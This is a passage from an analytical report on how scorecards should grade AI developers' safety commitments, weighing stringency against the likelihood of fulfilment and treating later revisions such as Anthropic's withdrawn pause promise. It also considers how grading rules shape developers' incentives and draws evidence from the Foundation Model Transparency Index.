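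Two graders can reach the same total while disagreeing about both how protective a promise is and how likely it is to be kept. Suppose one gives a promise a stringency of 90 and a 50% chance of fulfilment, while the other gives it 70 and 70%. With a fallback of 20, both arrive at an expected protection of 55. If they publish only that number, they appear to agree.

### Two developers on a chart

Two scores fit on a chart, with probability of fulfilment on the horizontal axis and stringency on the vertical axis. One developer clearly beats another when it is both higher and further right, because it promises more and is more likely to deliver. Neither Developer A nor Developer B beats the other in this way, because A's strict promise that it will probably break (S = 90, p = 0.35) puts it higher, while B's modest promise that it will probably keep (S = 50, p = 0.7) puts it further right.

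Developer C, from the discussion of expected values, has a stringency of 30 and a 50% chance of fulfilment. B clearly beats C. A is 60 points ahead of C on stringency but 15 percentage points behind on probability, so the rule gives no verdict. That is too cautious, because A's expected protection is much higher than C's if both have fallbacks of 20 points. Requiring a lead on both scores avoids choosing weights, but it leaves some easy comparisons unsettled.

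Readers can draw a curve through B that joins all the points with the same expected protection as B. If the fallback is 20, the curve passes through a stringency of 62 at a probability of 50%, and 80 at 35%. A is above this curve, so A is better. If the fallback is zero, the curve reaches 100 at a probability of 35%, and A is below it, so B is better. People who disagree about whether A or B is better can therefore accept the same two scores and disagree only about where to draw the curve.

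Even a developer that leads on both scores may offer less expected protection if its fallback is worse. Suppose developer D has a stringency of 52 and a 72% chance of fulfilment, both slightly better than B's, but would drop all its safeguards if it broke its promise. Its expected protection is 0.72 × 52, or about 37, compared with 41 for B, which has a fallback of 20. A chart of the two scores should therefore print each developer's fallback next to its point, or at least warn readers when the fallback is unknown.

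The points also need error bars. If the estimates of A's and B's probabilities each have a standard deviation of 0.18, as for a developer that has kept three promises out of four, and the errors are independent, there is about a 92% chance that B is more reliable. That is fairly good evidence, but it comes from a gap of 35 percentage points, and real gaps can be much smaller. Anthropic and OpenAI are so close, both in SaferAI's scores for text and in Wang and colleagues' scores for conduct, that a chart should show them as tied.

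Adding more scores makes clear verdicts rarer. If two developers' scores were unrelated and never tied, one developer would be ahead on both scores half the time with two scores, but ahead on all seven only one time in 64 with seven. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so the problem is less severe in practice. In the invented example by Alaga and colleagues, one framework is at least as good as the other on all seven criteria and better on at least one in four of the ten pairs. Two scores settle more comparisons than seven and still separate how protective a commitment is from how likely it is to be kept.

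A developer that scores high on both scales may still be dangerous. As one commenter on AI Lab Watch pointed out, a company can rank first and still pose an unacceptable risk. The stringency scale therefore needs a mark showing how much protection would be enough, if graders can agree on one.

### The case for a single number

The best argument for one score is that people will use it. When AI Lab Watch launched, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested publishing a simple version that people could share, and cited an animal welfare group whose election scorecards spread widely. Stein-Perlman agreed that the site was bad at getting public attention, and wrote that a version designed to do so would need a well-regarded organisation behind it, recognised experts to do the scoring and criteria that more people could accept. The Future of Life Institute's index, now in its fourth edition,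 fits much of that description. Its key findings begin with which companies are on top, which moved up or down, and which came last.

Readers can also combine the scores badly. If Alaga and colleagues are right that people will average separate grades, then without a total each reader will make up a formula, and most will choose a worse one than the grader would. A legislator or journalist usually knows less than the grader about how likely a company is to keep its word, and much less about what protection would remain if it didn't. Reporting only the two scores therefore leaves the hardest part of the work to the people least equipped to do it.

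A single score can also be hard to interpret, a problem that came up when Stein-Perlman relaunched AI Lab Watch in May 2025. In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as much better than any existing substitute, and one of the site's designers said they helped readers find the interesting parts of a large amount of text. But another commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and nobody in the thread answered.

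Reporting two scores lets people check each one. A fulfilment probability of 37% means that the developer should keep about 37 of every 100 promises like this one that come due, and later events can show whether the grader was right. Stringency has a less exact meaning, but anyone can check it against the text of the commitment. Neither check works once a grader blends the two. If a developer with an expected protection of 44.5 breaks its promise, an observer can't tell from that number whether the grader expected it to. This is a stronger reason for publishing two scores than the added detail Alaga and colleagues cite, because detail is only useful if someone can do something with it.

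A grader who publishes two scores can also publish a total, as long as readers can see how it was calculated and change the assumptions. In 2024, a reader asked for something like this so that people could try different weights, and Stein-Perlman made a spreadsheet of AI Lab Watch's scores. The Future of Life Institute's readers could not do the same because the institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential.

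For developers A and B, a short entry could list each one's stringency and probability, then note that A leads on expected protection if the fallback is 20 points and B leads if it is below 10. A newspaper might still report only that A is ahead, but anyone who wanted to dispute the ranking would know to question the fallback figure.

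## How should a scorecard treat a commitment that is later revised?

Developers often rewrite their safety frameworks, so a commitment may change a few months after a grader has scored its stringency and the probability that it will be kept. Zhu found that most such changes weaken or remove a commitment. A scorecard that grades only the newest text will reflect the weaker promise, but it will give the same mark to a developer that has just abandoned a strong promise and to one that never made it.

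A revision penalty would separate those two developers by taking points off the one that backed down. Graders first have to decide whether they are penalising a developer for weakening the protection it promised, for giving no reason, or for making the change shortly before it would have had to act. Without a reason, outsiders can't tell whether the developer learned something or just found the promise inconvenient. A late change suggests that the developer keeps promises only while doing so is easy. These problems can occur separately. For example, a developer can explain a retreat at length but still make it at a suspicious moment, or tighten a promise without explaining why.

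Companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including xAI and Google, promised to give reasons for any changes to their frameworks. A signatory that weakens its framework without explaining why has therefore broken that promise, which is a fault separate from the weakening itself.

### What SaferAI does with a weaker text

xAI and Google DeepMind both published new versions of their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them. The researchers compared the old wording with the new and listed the criteria on which each company lost marks.

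| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | Where the score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside specialists will test the safeguards | xAI "may" show vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications | Outside checks on safeguards and tests; outside auditors |
| xAI | It "would" take a range of steps and would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may" take them, and "may notify" law enforcement | Outside checks; auditors; emergency procedures; sharing information |
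| Google DeepMind | Monitoring after release draws on four listed kinds of evidence, such as attempted misuse | "Post-market monitoring", with no list | Checking that safeguards still work |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Checking that safeguards still work |
| Google DeepMind | AI research threshold gives doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example; two cyberattack thresholds with numbers | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates"; one cyberattack threshold | Defining thresholds; risk tolerance |
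| Google DeepMind | Nothing on competitors' risks | It can justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors | Risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |

Every lost point in the table comes from the ordinary checklist, which gives fewer points for weaker wording. Stelling and colleagues criticise both companies for not justifying the changes, but deduct no points for this. They accept that a company may have found its old commitments badly designed, or may have simplified a document without changing its internal practice. But they object that outsiders can't distinguish these cases from a real retreat without a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

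The researchers do not give the earlier scores, but some of the losses can be estimated. Google DeepMind now scores 75% for checking that its safeguards work. SaferAI scores in fixed steps, so the earlier text must have earned 90% or 100%. The company now scores 10% for stating a risk tolerance in words. If it previously scored 25%, the next step up, the drop lowered its overall score by only about a third of a point out of 100, because that criterion carries 2.3% of the total. That is very little for a set of changes that now allow the company to release a model because rivals' models are dangerous too.

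Removing a number also makes a commitment harder to test, which the score doesn't capture. METR could test Anthropic's claims about the pace of AI progress in November 2026 because Anthropic's policy defines its threshold as a doubling. Google DeepMind's earlier wording would have allowed a similar test. Under its newer wording, "historical rates", evaluators would first have to agree on which rates to use.

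SaferAI had already treated an explained change in the same way. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported that SaferAI's first ratings put Anthropic ahead of five other companies with 2.2 out of 5, a "moderate" score. After Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy on 15 October 2024, SaferAI marked the company down for replacing precise thresholds with general descriptions. In the first version, one trigger for stricter safeguards was a 50% success rate on tasks testing for early signs of self-replication. In the second version, the trigger was instead the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. The old threshold was less firm than it looked, though, because another passage in the policy suggested that the tasks were only examples.

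Anthropic announced the update openly. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) calls the new approach more flexible and says that the company was keeping its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But the second version made that promise easier to set aside. According to Williams and Freund, the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. A reader who relied on the summary at the top of the announcement would not have expected that change. A grader therefore has to compare the old and new texts, even when the developer explains the changes.

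### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The most discussed revision so far is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 24 February 2026. Anthropic opened version 2.2 by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in version 3.0.

Anthropic explained its reasons in a post on the same day. It had hoped that models would cross its thresholds clearly enough to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly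 because such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish.

The company also said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were prioritising competitiveness and growth, while the safeguards for future models looked too hard for one company to put in place alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have kept its promises on paper by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

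Williams and Freund also describe an argument about incentives. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive measures or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. If the promise made the company less willing to report danger, withdrawing it could give a grader better evidence about whether the company keeps its other promises.

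Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal post. Williams and Freund report that he acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause, and that he thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post, adds that he considers the whole strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals, and that he was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. If the company shares his reasoning, a grader who accepts it as sincere should also expect Anthropic to avoid or drop other specific promises that become burdensome.

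Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked Anthropic's update at first and then warmed to it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which the company believed would end its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the promise but use the exception for rivals' behaviour, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something in return, which they think was the best option. Anthropic offered regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and a public list of safety goals. Williams and Freund value both, but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also think it could have made other firm promises that would have burdened it little, such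 as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability level.

Their account also shows why a single verdict of "explained" is too coarse for a revision of this size:

- Anthropic explained at length why it withdrew the pause.
- It moved protection against theft by state-level attackers from its own promises to its recommendations for the industry, and gave the difficulty of acting alone as the reason.
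- It stopped promising an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job. The reports on risk may cover some of the same ground.
- It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, and the policy does not explain why.

Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks because it no longer thinks they are likely to be catastrophic, which may be right. The grader should ask for a reason for each weakened commitment. If the penalty for not explaining a change applied to whole documents, the long essay on pausing would count as an explanation for this removal too.

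The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, describing the retreat from pausing as a "moving goalpost". One judged that Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They saw the same pattern at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose frameworks also allow them to relax safeguards when competitors do less. If every company's safeguards depend on its rivals' safeguards, each retreat allows the others to retreat too.

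The worry about a race to the bottom is reasonable, but Anthropic can't have caused all of it. OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, and Google DeepMind had also allowed itself to weigh competitors' risks before version 3.0. Only Meta's new framework and a minor Google DeepMind update came later, both in April 2026, and the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic influenced either. A grader shouldn't lower Anthropic's score for other companies' decisions without better evidence.

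The timing of the change looks worse now than it did in February, when Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. On 10 November the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which Williams and Freund say matches the higher of its two older thresholds for AI research. The old policy would probably have required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place, which it had never fully defined, or else to pause or invoke its exception. Anthropic dropped that promise about eight and a half months before it might have applied.

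That gap has two possible explanations. Perhaps Anthropic saw the trigger coming and removed the obligation. Or perhaps it learned that the obligation was unworkable because it was getting close enough to test it. Outsiders could not have measured the gap in February, so scorers should reassess a revision when the old trigger occurs.

### A grade that rose after the retreat

After Anthropic dropped the promise, the Future of Life Institute raised the company's grade for safety frameworks from C+ to B-. The C+ appeared in the Winter 2025 index, which used evidence up to 8 November 2025, and the B- in the Summer 2026 index.

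| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Its framework between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | New version without the pause, plus a second document |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Unchanged since April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Version 3.1 published in April 2026 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | New framework published in April 2026 |
| xAI | D+ | D | Unchanged since August 2025 |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | None published |
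| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | None published |
| DeepSeek | F | F | None published |

Anthropic's grade moved by only one step, which does not show that the reviewers forgave the retreat or that the new policy is better. Grades can move that much without a new text. xAI's fell by one step although its framework had not changed, and Alibaba Cloud's rose by one step although it still had no framework.

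Changes in the review panel and rounding are among the possible reasons for such movements. Six reviewers sat on both panels, while two left after the Winter edition and one joined for the Summer one. When seven people grade a company, replacing one who gave it a C with one who gives it a B+ raises the average by almost 0.2. Because of the index's rounding, a rise from 2.69 to 2.70 could turn a C+ into a B-.

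The evidence on Anthropic also changed, because in the summer the reviewers looked at its Responsible Scaling Policy together with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations. The framework defines large-scale harm with numbers, including more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in damage. Reviewers had been asking Anthropic for measurable thresholds since the Winter edition, so the framework may have gained the company points that the policy lost.

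The comparison does show that reviewers can condemn a revision in writing without lowering the grade. They may have deducted points for the withdrawn pause commitment and added more for the framework's detail, responsible officer and outside reviews, all of which they praised. The published grade doesn't show whether they did. A scorecard has to print the deduction separately if readers are to know how much a broken or withdrawn promise lowered a company's grade.

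### Three ways to charge for a revision

Expected-value scoring already handles some revisions without a penalty. Developer A, from the earlier examples, promises to stop all training, which gives S = 90, p = 0.35 and F = 20, for an expected protection of 44.5. Suppose A replaces that with a promise to keep dangerous models from the public, with S = 60, p = 0.7 and F unchanged. Expected protection rises to 48, even though S falls from 90 to 60. The public is better protected in expectation as long as p for the new promise is above about 0.61.

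This calculation puts Williams and Freund's case for honesty into numbers. It can also include their worry about lost pressure on the company. If dropping the strict promise also makes A more willing to neglect its ordinary safeguards, so that F falls from 20 to 8, the new promise is worth 44.4 and the gain disappears.

The formula still does not account for what the change implies about A's other promises, and it gives a developer that withdrew a promise the same score as one that never made it. A penalty could address either problem, and the choice of penalty makes a large difference. Suppose a developer has five commitments, each with S = 70, p = 0.6 and F = 20, so each is worth 50 points, as is the average. The estimate of p = 3/5 comes from a record of two promises kept out of three, with the uniform prior described earlier. The developer then weakens one commitment so that its S falls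 to 45. If p stays the same, that commitment is worth 35 and the average falls to 47.

The grader can apply a **fixed deduction** of, say, 5 points if the developer gives no reason for the revision. The developer then scores 47 with an explanation and 42 without. This is simple to apply and easy to see. But the 5 points don't stand for any amount of protection, and the developer loses the same amount whether it has softened one adjective or deleted its main safeguard. A grader could scale the deduction to the fall in S, but would still have to invent the rate.

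The grader treats the withdrawal as evidence about how the developer behaves and lowers p for its other commitments too. If the developer gives no reason, the grader adds one broken promise to the record, which lowers p from 0.6 (3/5) to 0.5 (3/6) for all five commitments and brings the average down to 42.5. A published reason allows a narrower adjustment. Suppose the developer explains that it can't keep the promise while its rivals do less, and two of its other four commitments are equally exposed to competition. The grader then lowers p to 0.5 for those two and leaves the rest at 0.6, and the average is 45.

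So under this method an explanation can reduce the penalty but not remove it. The grader can use the reason to identify which other promises are in danger, instead of doubting all of them. The penalty also depends on how many past promises the record covers. If a developer had kept 29 of 48 promises, which also gives an estimate of 0.6, one unexplained withdrawal would lower the average only from 47 to about 46.5.

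A grader could keep scoring the old text until the developer justifies the revision. This is meant to stop a company from escaping a promise by editing a web page. But it rewards silence, because the developer that gives no reason keeps its earlier 50 points, while the one that explains itself drops to 47.

The rule makes more sense as a way of keeping records. The grader scores protection on the new text but judges conduct by the old text. Suppose the trigger occurs and the developer does exactly what the new text requires. The grader counts a promise kept if the developer had explained the change, which raises p from 0.6 to 0.67, and a promise broken if it had not, which lowers p to 0.5. A grader who had already counted the withdrawal as a broken promise should not count it again.

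| Treatment of the weakened commitment | With a published reason | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Score the new text, no penalty | 47 | 47 |
| Fixed deduction of 5 points for silence | 47 | 42 |
| Lower p for other commitments | 45 | 42.5 |
| Points for the old text until a reason appears | 47 | 50 |

Timing can enter through p as well. A company that drops a promise just before the trigger has nearly failed the test, so the grader might count a whole broken promise. The grader might count only a quarter of one if the company withdraws years ahead, with no danger in sight. In the example, an unexplained change long before the trigger would then leave p at about 0.57 and the average at about 45.7, compared with an average of 42.5 for a change at the last moment. The quarter is a guess, and graders would have to publish it along with their estimate of how near the trigger was.

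If a scorecard adjusts p after a revision, the total still means expected protection, and later events can show whether the adjustment was right. But readers can't see the adjustment, so the scorecard should print p before and after the revision, with the old and new wording next to each other.

### Frameworks that ought to change

The main objection to any penalty for revision is that developers should revise their frameworks. Nobody knew in 2023 how to test a model for help with biological weapons, and a policy that never changed would soon be useless. METR lists an intention to update the policy over time among the common elements of these documents, and Anthropic says it always intended its policy to be a "living document". The rubric from the Centre for the Governance of AI counts regular updates as one sign of a framework's robustness. A scorecard that rewarded updates under one heading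 and penalised them under another would look inconsistent.

The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the rubric can reward a developer for reviewing its framework and still penalize it for weakening a commitment. Many revisions make a framework stronger. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. Version 3.2 let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. A penalty for every change would have punished Anthropic for improving its oversight, so the penalty has to apply only to commitments that became weaker.

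Weakening one commitment can improve the whole set. For example, a developer may find that a safeguard does nothing and drop it to spend the money on a better one. A grader who scored only the dropped commitment would mark the company down for a sensible decision, and a company that feared this might keep the useless safeguard. The grader therefore has to score the whole set of commitments before and after the change. If expected protection has risen, there is little to penalise except a failure to explain the change.

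Explanations for revised commitments are easier to count than to judge. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals, comes with a dated log of changes, and some entries would be hard to score under any rule. On 5 May 2026 the company moved a deadline for work on highly secure research systems from 15 May to 30 September. A change made ten days before a deadline ought to worry a grader, but the company also published its reasons. It said it had moved the resources to a broader programme of security improvements that it thought would do more good, and it had come to doubt that working on isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two.

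The first of those reasons can be checked, because the broader programme has its own target date of 1 July 2027. If Anthropic misses that too, the explanation will look much weaker. In October the company reported that it had "broadly achieved" the delayed work, but conceded that it had built prototypes without giving the same attention to physical security. The roadmap's goals are not binding, so a scorecard should penalise a missed date less than a broken promise. The entry is still a good model of what a grader needs, because it gives the old date, the new date and a reason that could turn out to be wrong.

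Another entry shows why graders can't rely on a developer's description of a change. On 10 July Anthropic announced that it had "clarified" when it must update the public version of Claude's constitution, its statement of how its models should behave. Previously it planned to do so within 90 days of a relevant internal update. Now the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text, inside or outside the company. Deployment normally comes after the internal update, so the public may wait longer. The new rule may well be more sensible, since the public version will match what the models have learned. But the deadline is looser, and a grader who searched the log for "weakened" would miss the change.

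In October the company retired the goal on the constitution altogether. It said it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended, which is closer to an admission that it fell short. It had also stopped routinely running one check on its training data, because the check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. That is how a company should learn from experience. A penalty for missing explanations would apply to neither, although a grader should lower p slightly for the first.

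Giving credit for explanations also favours developers with more staff. Anthropic can produce a long defence of a policy change, while a small developer may manage only two paragraphs. A fair scorer would disregard length and consider whether the developer identified the commitment it was weakening and gave a reason that outsiders could check. By that test, part of Anthropic's case for version 3.0 does well, since anyone can look up what RAND wrote about the highest level of security. Its central claim, that pausing alone would make the world less safe, does less well, because no one can observe what would have happened if it had paused.

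### What California requires

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law took effect in January 2026, after the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind that Stelling and colleagues criticised. If either company made similar changes today without giving a reason, it could break the law as well as its Seoul pledge.

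The requirement is narrower than a revision penalty. A developer can still weaken its framework as long as it gives a justification, and the law does not require the justification to be convincing. The law also gives developers one reason to weaken their frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking them and a weaker framework leaves fewer ways to be fined.

SB 53's requirement to justify changes may also cover less than readers expect. Anthropic says it complies with laws like SB 53 through public documents that include its Frontier Compliance Framework. If regulators treat that document as the framework the law refers to, Anthropic could rewrite its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy without having to justify the changes under SB 53. A grader tracking the company's commitments therefore needs to keep old copies of both documents and check whether a commitment removed from one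 remains in the other.

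## What would each design lead developers to do?

Scorecards, like California's fines, give developers incentives. A developer that wants the best grade will make whichever promise the scoring rule rewards most, which may not be the one that best protects the public.

### How strict a promise to make

Suppose a developer cares only about its grade, and its chance of keeping a promise (p) falls as the promise gets stricter (S rises). A simple model is p = 1 − S/100, which gives the developer a 70% chance of keeping a promise worth 30 points, a 40% chance of keeping one worth 60, and no chance of keeping one worth 100.

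If graders score only the text, the grade is S and the developer promises 100. It is certain to break that promise, so the public gets only the fallback (F), 20 points in this example.

Under the plain product, pS, promises of 40, 50 and 60 score 24, 25 and 24, so the developer chooses 50. Under the full formula, pS + (1 − p)F, promises of 50, 60 and 70 score 35, 36 and 35, so it chooses 60.

The two rules differ in how much protection they count as lost when the developer breaks its promise. Adding a point to S adds p points to the grade, because the developer delivers the extra protection only if it keeps its word. But it also lowers p by 0.01, which lowers the grade by S/100 under the product and by (S − F)/100 under the full formula. With F = 20, the gain and loss under the full formula balance at S = 60, where both are 0.4. The best S under the full formula is always halfway between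 F and 100. The full formula therefore leads a developer with better ordinary safeguards to promise more, because the public loses less if it breaks the promise.

With a fallback of 20, the public's expected protection is 20 points if graders score only the text, 35 if they use the product and 36 if they use the full formula. The product does almost as well as the full formula in this example, but it gives the developer no reason to maintain its fallback. If the developer scrapped its ordinary safeguards (F = 0), its product score would stay at 25, but the public's expected protection would fall from 35 to 25.

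Scoring the text alone also gives a developer no reason to hire the people who would carry out its promises. If a developer that has promised 60 points raises p by ten percentage points, it gains 6 points under the product, 4 under the full formula and none when only the text is scored.

These results depend on the assumed link between S and p. The table shows the value of S that earns the best grade under each of five links.

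| How p depends on S | Text alone | Plain product | Full formula, F = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily to zero: p = 1 − S/100 | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Falls slowly at first: p = 1 − (S/100)² | 100 | 58 | 65 |
| Falls quickly at first: p = (1 − S/100)² | 100 | 33 | 47 |
| Falls only to one half: p = 1 − S/200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 up to S = 40, then 0.1 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

A developer with an even chance of keeping the strictest possible promise would score highest under every rule by making that promise. The last row describes a developer with only enough money and staff for 40 points of protection, which would score highest under both the product and the full formula by promising exactly 40. Nobody has measured how the strictness of AI companies' promises relates to the chance that they keep them. In the study of climate pledges, even the direction of this relationship depended on whether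 the researchers used experts' ratings of ambition or an outside measure.

The grader's estimate of p also has to fall as promises get stricter. Suppose a developer has kept 30 of 40 mostly minor promises, and the grader applies the resulting estimate of 0.74 to all of the developer's promises. The grade then rises with S under both rules, and the developer's best choice is 100 again. Multiplying by p discourages exaggeration only if the grader estimates p separately for each commitment.

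Publishing two separate scores gives developers much less direction about how strict to be. If p = 1 − S/100, each extra point of stringency lowers reliability by one percentage point, so no promise beats another on both scores, and a reader who averaged them would give every promise 50. Each developer can choose the promise that suits it and advertise its better score. It can still improve its position by raising one score without lowering the other.

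A revision penalty changes what the developer promises only if it is large. Suppose graders score the text, and the developer quietly withdraws any promise it finds it can't keep. If the deduction for an unexplained withdrawal is a fixed 5 points, the developer's expected grade is 95% of S, so it still promises 100. If the deduction is S − F, the expected grade is S − (1 − p)(S − F). This is equivalent to the full formula, so the developer promises 60.

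A serious drawback of a large revision penalty, though, is that a developer can avoid the penalty by leaving a strict promise on its website and secretly breaking it. Graders would have to find these hidden breaches and penalize them more heavily than open withdrawals.

### Good grades for little protection

A developer can also raise its grade without changing how much protection it offers. Every remedy for this has a cost.

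Developers could raise their scores by making promises that nobody will test. For example, a company that builds small models can promise to stop training any model that could replace its entire research staff. The promise gets full marks for its text, and a generous grader might also give it a high probability of being kept, because no event will prove that estimate wrong. SaferAI has noted that companies far from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious documents.

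A rubric could score only promises that an outsider can check by a set date. Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report at least every six months would qualify, but most promises to pause would not, although they may matter most. Companies would also have a reason to fill their frameworks with promises to produce paperwork by set dates. A less strict rubric would give credit for a promise to pause only if outsiders can confirm that the company runs the tests that would detect the trigger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside audits of developers and cites evidence that third-party assessments have found safety and security problems that developers then fixed. But auditors need the company's cooperation, so a company could prevent a promise from being scored by refusing them access.

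**A company could score well by promising only what it already does.** Under the plain product, a promise worth 30 points that the company is 98% likely to keep scores 29, while the developer in the first example could score at most 25. The full formula gives the same promise 30, but the public would have had that much protection without it, because the company's existing safeguards are also its fallback.

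A floor on stringency would deny credit to promises below, say, 40 points. A floor set too high would encourage bluffing. With p = 1 − S/100 and a fallback of 20, a floor of 80 would push the developer from 60 to 80 and lower the public's expected protection from 36 points to 32. A floor of 90 would lower it to 27. A floor would also deny credit to routine promises, even though they can stop a company from cutting its safeguards later. Graders could avoid this by printing the improvement over the fallback, p(S − F), next to the total, though they would need a good estimate of the fallback.

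Developers have a reason to stay vague, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards" or that a later version is weaker. Stelling and colleagues find that developers tend to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, which has the same advantage. A revision penalty makes vagueness more attractive, because only developers that start with precise promises can be seen making them vaguer.

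The remedy is to score vague wording as missing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in three editions by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has moved in this direction. It scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their general-purpose models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. The 2025 edition requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically trained for.

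Strict scoring can penalize developers for admitting uncertainty. A developer that doesn't yet know how to measure a risk may invent a number to earn the point, or delete a vague statement that at least let outsiders know what the developer was worried about. Making the rules stricter also makes it hard to compare one edition of a scorecard with the next.

When undisclosed information scores zero, a company gains by publishing only what is easy to disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that 12 of 14 developers described their models' risks, but only five met the indicator for evaluating unintentional harm and only four met the one for intentional harm. Companies also chose which of their models to submit. The researchers asked for the flagship but couldn't verify the choice, so a company could have submitted its best-documented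 model.

A company may even do better by not taking part. The index's team contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition. Seven wrote reports on themselves, and the researchers wrote reports on six others they considered too important to leave out. The remaining ten, including Microsoft and NVIDIA, got no score. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

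Graders can reduce the reward for selective disclosure by crediting what a company does, whether or not the company has published it. They would need to interview staff, run their own tests or rely on auditors, which is expensive. Readers also could not check a grade based on confidential evidence. A company can stop an unwritten practice at any time, and if it gets the same credit for a practice as for a promise, it has less reason to commit in writing. A practice without a written commitment should therefore probably earn less credit.

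### Do developers respond to grades?

These incentives matter only if developers care about their grades. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. The transparency index provides the longest record for AI companies and was intended to change their behaviour as well as measure it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper on the first edition, states the aim of encouraging developers to share more. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* quotes Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, as hoping that comparison with competitors would motivate companies.

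| Edition | Average score | Companies scored | Indicators | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Same 100 | Companies wrote reports |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 derived from old ones, 55 new | 7 companies wrote reports; researchers wrote 6 |

The rise in scores in 2024 looks like a strong response to the first set of grades. All eight developers graded in both editions improved, by 19 points on average. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 processors for 74 days. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first model card for the model under review and gained 50 points.

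However, the researchers had also changed how they collected information, from searching for it themselves in 2023 to asking companies for it in 2024. The six developers new to the index in 2024 averaged 57.5, only a point below the eight that had been graded before. If low public grades had pushed companies to disclose more, the eight should have been well ahead, unless the newcomers had also reacted to the earlier grades. The request for a report probably mattered more than the earlier grade. Some companies told the researchers that they took part because customers had asked about transparency.

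Companies' responses to their draft grades in 2025 are more direct evidence. The researchers sent each company its provisional scores, and companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points between the draft and final versions, though some of the increase came from companies explaining information that the researchers had misjudged.

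The index also seems to have prompted companies to disclose more about how they protect model weights. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of 16 companies a zero in this area. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, partly because the index prompted new disclosures, according to Wan and colleagues. The two studies cover different companies and use different standards, so the gain may be smaller than it looks. But it suggests that a scorecard can improve the evidence available for estimating p.

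IBM scored highest in 2025, with 95 points. Almost all its answers follow the format of the examples the researchers gave companies, as you would expect if it were writing for the grader. But IBM also disclosed that it had spent about $10 million on one of its models, and only one other company in the index gave such a figure. Writing for the grader can produce useful information if the rubric requires specific facts. A safety scorecard that checks only whether a company has a policy would be more likely to get well-formatted policies.

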